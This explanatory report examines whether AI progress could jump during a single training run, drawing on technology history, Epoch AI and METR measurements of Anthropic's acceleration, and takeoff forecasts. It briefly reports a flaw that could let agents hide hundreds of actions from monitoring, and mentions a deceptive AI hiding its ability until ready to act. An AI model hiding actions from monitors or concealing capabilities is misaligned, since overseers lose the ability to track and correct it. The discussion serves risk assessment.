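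However, people would have to agree on what they were seeing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the question, because experts with different assumptions would interpret the same data differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that capabilities could speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond.

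Reports would become less useful as progress accelerated. If a company reported every three months and a jump came just after one report, the government might not hear of it until the next. At ten times today's speed, those three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. A limit on growth has a similar weakness, because a sudden jump would exceed it before anyone could measure the change.

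The monitors may have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that Dawn Song, one of Chan's co-authors, told reporters that people already can't supervise agents without help from other AI systems.

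If the jump came from learning during the run, frequent tests by the developer would matter more than reports to a government, because only the developer could detect the jump within hours. An auditor could check that those tests took place and that someone had authority to stop the run. If the jump came after the run, a rule requiring outside tests before internal use would be well timed, because the company would have a finished model but wouldn't yet have put thousands of copies to work. Chan and colleagues propose such tests, but governments would have to adopt them beforehand, and in September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

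## Whether past technology and recent models show real jumps

Governments deciding how much to prepare for a jump in AI would want to know how often technological progress jumps. Records for some technologies go back centuries, and developers have a few years of regular test scores for AI models.

### How to measure a jump

Researchers measure a jump by fitting a curve to earlier progress and calculating when that curve would have reached the new level. The size of the jump is the time between that date and the actual one, expressed in months or years of normal progress. If the trend is a straight line, this equals how far the new score is above the predicted score, divided by the usual yearly rise.

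Explosives are an extreme case. Engineers rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same job. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) traces these ratings from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 for the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Reaching 4,500 would have taken about another 5,600 years if ratings had kept doubling every 500 years, or about 3 million years if they had kept rising in a straight line. The jump is enormous either way, but its size in years depends heavily on which curve is used.

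The size of a jump can depend on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a steady growth trend. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity, in this case in the late 1860s. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only about 11 to 13 years early.

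### What AI Impacts found in the history of technology

Grace was summarising work by the research group AI Impacts, which looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 case studies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts a jump as large if it brought at least a hundred years of progress at once, and as moderate if it brought ten to a hundred. The group found 88 jumps of at least moderate size, 39 of them large. Many were in short or noisy records, where it was hard to tell what normal progress would have been. Grace judged that only ten events had produced a large jump away from a clear trend. Six of them were:

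| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week | Under a day |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | Fastest liner | About 4 times as fast |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Greatest altitude reached | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
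| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York | 14 hours | 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | About 30 K | Over 90 K |

The others were nuclear weapons, the Great Eastern, a second transatlantic telegraph and New York's George Washington Bridge.

Several of these jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the best liners reached around 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes didn't have the range to cross until 1919, and by then they were much faster than ships. Ballistic missiles also had to reach a threshold, since they must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone watching rockets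 improve faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

The study doesn't measure how often a typical technology jumps, because AI Impacts chose trends that it suspected of jumping and offered bounties for suggestions. Of these trends, 32% had at least one large, clear jump, which Grace treats as an upper bound at best. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If AI models set ten new records a year and each had that chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one in any year would be about 13%. But the comparison is loose, because many of the historical trends lasted for decades or centuries, while an AI trend that began in 2022 or 2023 is too short to extend sensibly by a hundred years.

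How often a trend jumped also depended on what it measured. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. A broad score for AI ability is more like a measure of overall performance, which jumped less often than individual features. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

Grace also noticed that jumps tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends that had such changes, fourteen had at least one that coincided with a jump. After the superconductor in the table, for example, the record temperature climbed to about 125 K by 1988.

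### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

AI progress seems to have had a break of this sort in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of ability. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, released fourteen months later, scores about 150. The other three measures were METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

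The mathematics index works like Elo ratings, with questions as the opponents. A model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch's researchers choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers, which lets them compare models that took different tests.

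A flexible enough curve can fit almost any set of past scores, so Epoch judged curves by how well they forecast later scores. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, using only the earliest data, and checked each curve's predictions over the next six months. They then added a data point, refitted the curves and tested them again, repeating these steps until the data ran out.

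Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily steepening curves fit nearly as well, so the data can't establish the exact growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The other three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers.

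The break coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. It therefore looks like the effect of a new training method that developers introduced deliberately, and it is not evidence that an ordinary training run crossed a hidden threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump produced by a single run is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but it was unclear whether it was much better at finding them in practice. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress on the capability index in two months.

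In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, gave several possible reasons for the result. It might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after its earlier models lagged on the index, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it had about five times as many weights. If so, Anthropic had brought forward progress that would have come later anyway, and couldn't keep up the same pace. The Great Eastern is a historical parallel, since apparently nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

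This explanation fits the numbers fairly well. If Mythos had five times as many weights and trained on the same amount of data, it used about five times as much computing power. At Epoch's rates, more computing power and better algorithms together increase effective training compute 15-fold a year, so a sudden fivefold increase equals about seven months of progress, which is close to the size of the jump. However, the model's size is a guess based on its price.

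A reader of *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released after Mythos Preview, had stayed on the old trend. This also suggests that Mythos's jump was a one-off gain from its size. But Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's output, and that training may have kept the smaller model on trend.

Todd also suggested a way to check the index. If it was right, Mythos should be able to complete tasks of about six hours with 80% success. The version of METR's chart in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, shows Mythos at four hours, so the jump on that measure was smaller than the index had suggested.

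### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers could not tell a single large step from a lasting acceleration using only the models Anthropic had released, and METR got access to some unreleased ones. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at a level equal to about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

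The reviewers held about fifteen interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models. They also saw data on training compute, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

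METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the old rate, Anthropic's best models would improve as much during a nine-month training run as they used to in eighteen months.

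Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it was very unsure. On that estimate, if growth rose to 1.9 times its old rate, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, the feedback loop in Forethought's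 models has already started, although AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and doesn't replace them.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR also warned that its own estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

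Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Naam called it irresponsible for a company in Anthropic's position to withhold such evidence.

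METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

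### One step or a steeper slope

Anthropic's public models alone could have a simpler explanation, a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Thezvi found this explanation reasonable until METR published scores for the unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic estimate, based on fewer models, put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. Adding the new models raised it to 1.9.

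The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames and dates of three of these models. Training of Model 2 ended in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These dates are what make the models so informative. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The table compares two explanations, using the number of points gained since October 2025:

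| Months since October 2025 | Old trend | Old trend plus one step in month 6 | Steeper slope from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| 12 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 29.0 |

Both explanations predict the same score in month 6, when Mythos Preview appeared. By month 12 their predictions differ by nearly 7 points, almost half a year's progress at the old rate. The unreleased models fall between months 9 and 12, and their scores were closer to the steeper line.

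In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. AI's help would plausibly take time to affect new models, because training takes months and researchers need time to learn to use a new tool. Dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. The error bars are wide enough that some of the pattern could be noise.

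The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's could be the same effect of reinforcement learning, a year later.

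This would help explain why METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included all developers, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be part of the old trend. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI's contribution grew during 2026, but the evidence for that view is mostly redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, the recent record shows a new training method spreading from one company to another, and provides much less evidence about AI improving itself.

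### Benchmarks and real research work

Naam's main criticism is that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. A common rule of thumb is that every five points on the capability index double the length of task a model can complete with 80% success. Data from inside the companies suggest that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The 16-minute figure already includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

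Part of this gap was expected. METR bases its task lengths on people with general skills, and an expert in the task's field may be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam's more important finding is that the gap between benchmark and real task lengths is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly than expected from benchmark trends. A constant gap would not be evidence for or against acceleration, because if benchmark tasks were always 33 times as long as real ones, both lengths would double at the same rate.

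OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) allows a rough check over a longer period. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every moment, as in the example of the 500-step task, this doubling means that models could handle tasks 1.9 times as long. By the rule of thumb, seven months at Anthropic's recent pace on the index would have let them handle tasks about ten times as long.

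The comparison is crude because it involves two companies and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. Even so, doubling the success rate on such tasks in seven months, though fast, is much less progress than the index suggests. In October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. These figures fit Epoch's warning that acceleration may be concentrated in tasks that computers can easily check, and they give little sign of a jump in general ability.

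### From finished models to events inside a run

Nearly all of these data have one score per finished model, which reveals little about how the model improved during training. A model seven months ahead of trend could have improved evenly throughout its run, or made most of its gains in a single week of reinforcement learning. It could also owe part of its score to better tools added after training. The Mythos scores can't show which of these happened. Even a model that ends exactly on trend may have learned many skills abruptly.

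Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training within about four months of each other, so they can't have come from successive nine-month runs. Their runs must have overlapped, or some must have started from the same pretrained model. A monthly rise in the company's best score therefore doesn't show how fast any one model was improving.

Dprkay noticed that two unreleased entries on METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and guessed that each pair consists of different checkpoints of one pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. If the guess is right, there was no large jump between those checkpoints, but two pairs are far too few to show how training runs usually go.

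A long series of finished models without a big jump would still be evidence that such jumps are uncommon. If thirty frontier models in a row showed no jump large enough to count as a takeoff, a chance of more than about 10% per model would be hard to believe. A 5% chance would still be plausible, because thirty models would then all avoid a jump about 21% of the time. These estimates assume that future runs resemble past ones, which they may not if AI takes over more of the research. Checkpoint scores would provide evidence much faster, since a run with fifty tested checkpoints has forty-nine intervals in which a jump could appear.

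## What forecasters expect, and how well they have done

Forecasters who study the same record disagree about when AI will far surpass people and how progress will unfold. Some expect AI's abilities to follow an accelerating curve, while others expect them to depart abruptly from any trend projected beforehand. A forecaster can be wrong about the date by years and still be right that progress would be gradual, so the two kinds of error should be judged separately.

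### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the shape of AI takeoff in late 2021. Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it doubled over one, and over eight years before it doubled over two. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so he was predicting an obvious boom before any faster growth. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

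Christiano's main reason was that people who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been useful. He applied this to self-improvement too: AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. He compared a sudden leap to the jump in sales at a company that makes brilliant products but hires its first salespeople years late. The jump would be that large only because the managers had missed something obvious, and he thought AI companies wanted useful abilities too badly to make that mistake.

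Yudkowsky answered with examples of inventions that had no slightly worse version. The Wright brothers didn't lengthen the wings of an aeroplane that almost flew, and nobody dropped a weaker atomic bomb the year before Hiroshima. He also thought past trends would stop being a guide to future progress once machines did the research. Chip density used to double about every 18 months. If the researchers' minds ran a million times faster, they would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds, and only factories and experiments would slow them down.

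Smooth progress might not look smooth to people living through it. The essay imagines an AI whose ability starts at 0.1 on some scale and triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. At that rate, the best AI would go from 66 to about 150 during one nine-month training run, without any break in the trend.

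World output is a poor test of which forecasters are right. Yudkowsky expected regulators to keep useful AI off the market for years, and thought a deceptive AI might hide its ability until it was ready to act. In either case, the economy could stay flat while AI ability rose steadily, and a gradual takeoff would look sudden to economists.

AI's contribution to AI research is more informative. If Christiano is right, it should be small before it becomes large. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which looks like the mediocre self-improvement he predicted. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who can argue that AI hasn't yet reached his threshold. The best evidence for his view would be a model far above the trend whose immediate predecessor had shown almost no sign of its abilities.

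### Davidson's calculation

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, Tom Davidson tried to calculate how fast takeoff would be instead of arguing from examples. He first estimated how many times as much effective training compute developers need for AI that can do all cognitive tasks as for AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times, but he considered anything from about 10 to 100 million times plausible.

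He then estimated the speed. With human investment alone, a rough calculation gave eight years, and a more careful one with extra bottlenecks gave twelve. Letting AI help with the research cut this to five. The median across many random combinations of assumptions was about three years.

Davidson adjusted these results by judgement, partly to allow for discontinuities that his model couldn't represent. His final estimates were:

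| Chance of a takeoff at least this fast | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

For research, this works out at about a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, 30% that it lasts less than three years and 70% that it lasts less than ten. The research column has longer times because AI would probably start automating research earlier than the rest of the economy.

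Whether one generation of models could cross the gap depends largely on how big it is. At the current rates Epoch AI estimates, effective training compute grows 15-fold a year, so a model that comes nine months after another has about 7.6 times as much. A 10,000-fold gap would take about 3.4 years to cross, or four to five generations. A tenfold gap, the bottom of Davidson's range, would take ten months. In that case, one model might do a fifth of cognitive work and the next nearly all of it, even though effective compute had grown smoothly.

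Davidson has since concentrated on what happens after AI can do all AI research. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth estimated a 30 to 60% chance of a software explosion if the number of chips stayed fixed. His more recent toy model predicts superintelligence about a year after AI can do all AI research, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

That toy model is one of several the AI Futures Project used in November 2026. The group, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion that passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

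The group has since moved its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier forecasts.

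The large revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median estimate for reaching this point was previously about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

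Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
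| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These methods all extend existing trends, some in a straight line and others with acceleration, and none assumes a jump. Their dates still differ by about 16 months, or nearly the length of two training runs. The full model gives a later date if its simulations must also match an estimate that AI's speed-up was only about 1.2-fold in May 2026.

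Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large break from the trend. The trend has steepened since then, so full automation by that date would now require a smaller break from it, and the group can project it for 2027 without assuming a breakthrough.

The blogger thezvi, who also followed the revision, was more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also doubts that recursive self-improvement will start at any single moment. He expects people to become gradually less involved while each advance brings the next one sooner.

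### Does Christiano now expect a jump?

Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in November 2026 as a private individual. In the version published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he describes a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also says any such figure is a personal opinion, because there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past events to base it on.

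In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and puts the risk of a takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%.

The process behind these alarming forecasts is gradual. Christiano expects AI to do more and more of the work of AI development, which increases the amount and quality of research labour and so speeds up each next round. His evidence is that progress has roughly doubled in speed over the past 6 to 12 months, despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. He is describing fast progress over a series of models, not ordinary training that carries one model past a hidden threshold.

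Paul Christiano has changed his mind much more about when AI progress will happen than about how it will unfold. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he calls the speed of progress the most obvious thing he got wrong. Thezvi adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

By Christiano's old economic test, however, the outcome he now fears would count as a fast takeoff. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output soon doubled in a single year, there would have been no four-year doubling first. His 2021 forecast allowed for this by giving a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance. But the test is little help in judging whether ability jumps within a training run, because the economy could take off abruptly after years of steady growth in AI ability.

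His argument comes closest to describing a jump when he discusses mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told his audience that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. Many problems can also be solved in a short time without a sudden gain in ability. If hundreds of open problems are only a little too hard for today's mathematicians, a steadily improving AI will solve none of them for years and then many within months.

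Thezvi's summary of the interview also mentions the possibility of ten years of AI progress in one year. A nine-month run would then span seven and a half years of progress at today's rate. But developers would have good reason to shorten their runs, to about 32 days by Epoch AI's formula. A run of that length would span about ten and a half months of progress at today's rate, only slightly more than a run of the best length does now, so a takeoff would still be spread over many runs.

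### Other forecasts from 2026

Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to the May show notes of Shapira's *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026). In October, Clark went further in a speech to the International Monetary Fund. In his introduction to the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he called it evident that "we’re in the early stages of the singularity". If he is right, the process began before any dramatic training run, which fits a long acceleration better than a sudden break. Clark helps lead a company that is trying to automate research, so he knows more than most forecasters but isn't neutral.

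Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes AI takeover within months as an outlier view even in AI safety circles, where most people think such extreme risks are probably a few years away. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also called for far more and better evidence.

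Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, by contrast, said in November 2026 that they expect human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, to set the pace of its effects. Their forecast is mainly about impact, so it leaves open how abruptly capabilities might rise. But it casts doubt on scenarios in which a jump in capabilities at a laboratory changes the world within weeks.

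In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the forecasts of ability themselves, extending his criticism of benchmarks to AI 2027 and to extrapolations from METR's chart. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable figures, while the AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's work at Anthropic. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the companies or between the types of work measured, since METR's measurement covers well-specified tasks and Naam's data cover whatever the staff needed done.

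### What researchers say when asked

Individual forecasters may not be typical of AI researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them at leading AI companies or universities. They had invited 182, so 14% took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. The interviews show how some well-informed people reason, but the percentages who gave each answer don't represent the field.

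Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power. Seventeen participants described a gradual path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects.

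The interviewers asked whether there was a clear, continuous path to automated research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought so, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One company researcher described a "bootstrapping level", which a model reaches once it can judge its own answers well enough to improve without people. Another objected to the all-or-nothing view that "one day somebody will try it and get it working", and expected a much more gradual change.

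Participants heard an intelligence explosion defined as AI building better AI, faster each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no people. The definition is broad enough that someone who expects this to take a decade and someone who expects it to take a week would agree that an intelligence explosion will happen.

AI Impacts asked a more precise question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. Most of those who answered gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. But five years is long enough for six consecutive nine-month training runs, so their answers are weak evidence about what could happen within one. Neither study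 reports what researchers think about a jump within a single run.

### Wrong about the date

Forecasters have often expected AI milestones to arrive later than they did. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An OpenAI model reached that standard in 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's forecast date for the first general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years. Davidson's 2023 model had a median of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Project now gives a similar milestone a substantial chance of arriving before 2028.

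Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most were again too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own estimates for the end of 2026 were also too low, even though they were meant to describe a continuation of the trend. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

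Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) reports his defence that this came true at Anthropic, though not everywhere. The blogger still considers the prediction clearly wrong. Anthropic's own figure of more than 80% for May 2026 doesn't settle whether the prediction came true at Anthropic.

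AI 2027 was also too early at first. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model managed 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction. By July, they had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and by November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures measure different things, but they show that a forecast that looks too early can start to look too late within a year.

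### Wrong about the shape

Errors about the course of AI progress are harder to find, because few forecasters describe the events leading to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Kokotajlo did so in a 2021 blog post about the years to 2026. He got some dates wrong. AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and American limits on chip exports to China also came more than a year earlier than he expected. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted had not appeared by 2025. But Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the post read like a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the period. Alexander was not an independent judge, because he was working with Kokotajlo by then. Still, the example suggests that a forecaster can get the general course of events right several years ahead.

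Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast that AI would manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test suite if the results could be checked easily and with few resources. The actual figure was about twenty times, and possibly far more than a hundred. AI ability varied much more across tasks than expected. This matters for forecasting a jump because a model could improve suddenly at work that a computer can check while barely improving at other work.

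Forecasters also misjudged the recent acceleration. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate is well above that, at about 2, though its range of plausible values, 1.3 to 3, starts at the top of Greenblatt's. He was wrong partly because the curve bent upwards sooner than expected, but this happened over many months, not suddenly within a single training run.

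### From past surprise to future unpredictability

This record supports wide ranges for the date of a takeoff, though some people go further and conclude that nobody could predict one. Small changes in a forecast of smooth progress can move its date a long way, as Kokotajlo's April revision shows. He cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one.

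Suppose that AI can now do one-hour tasks, that a working year has 2,000 hours and that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate. The old assumptions require 12.6 doublings, which take 69 months. The new ones require 11, which take 44. The milestone arrives more than two years earlier, although both forecasts describe perfectly steady growth. (Kokotajlo's real model is more complicated, and his date moved by about a year and a half.)

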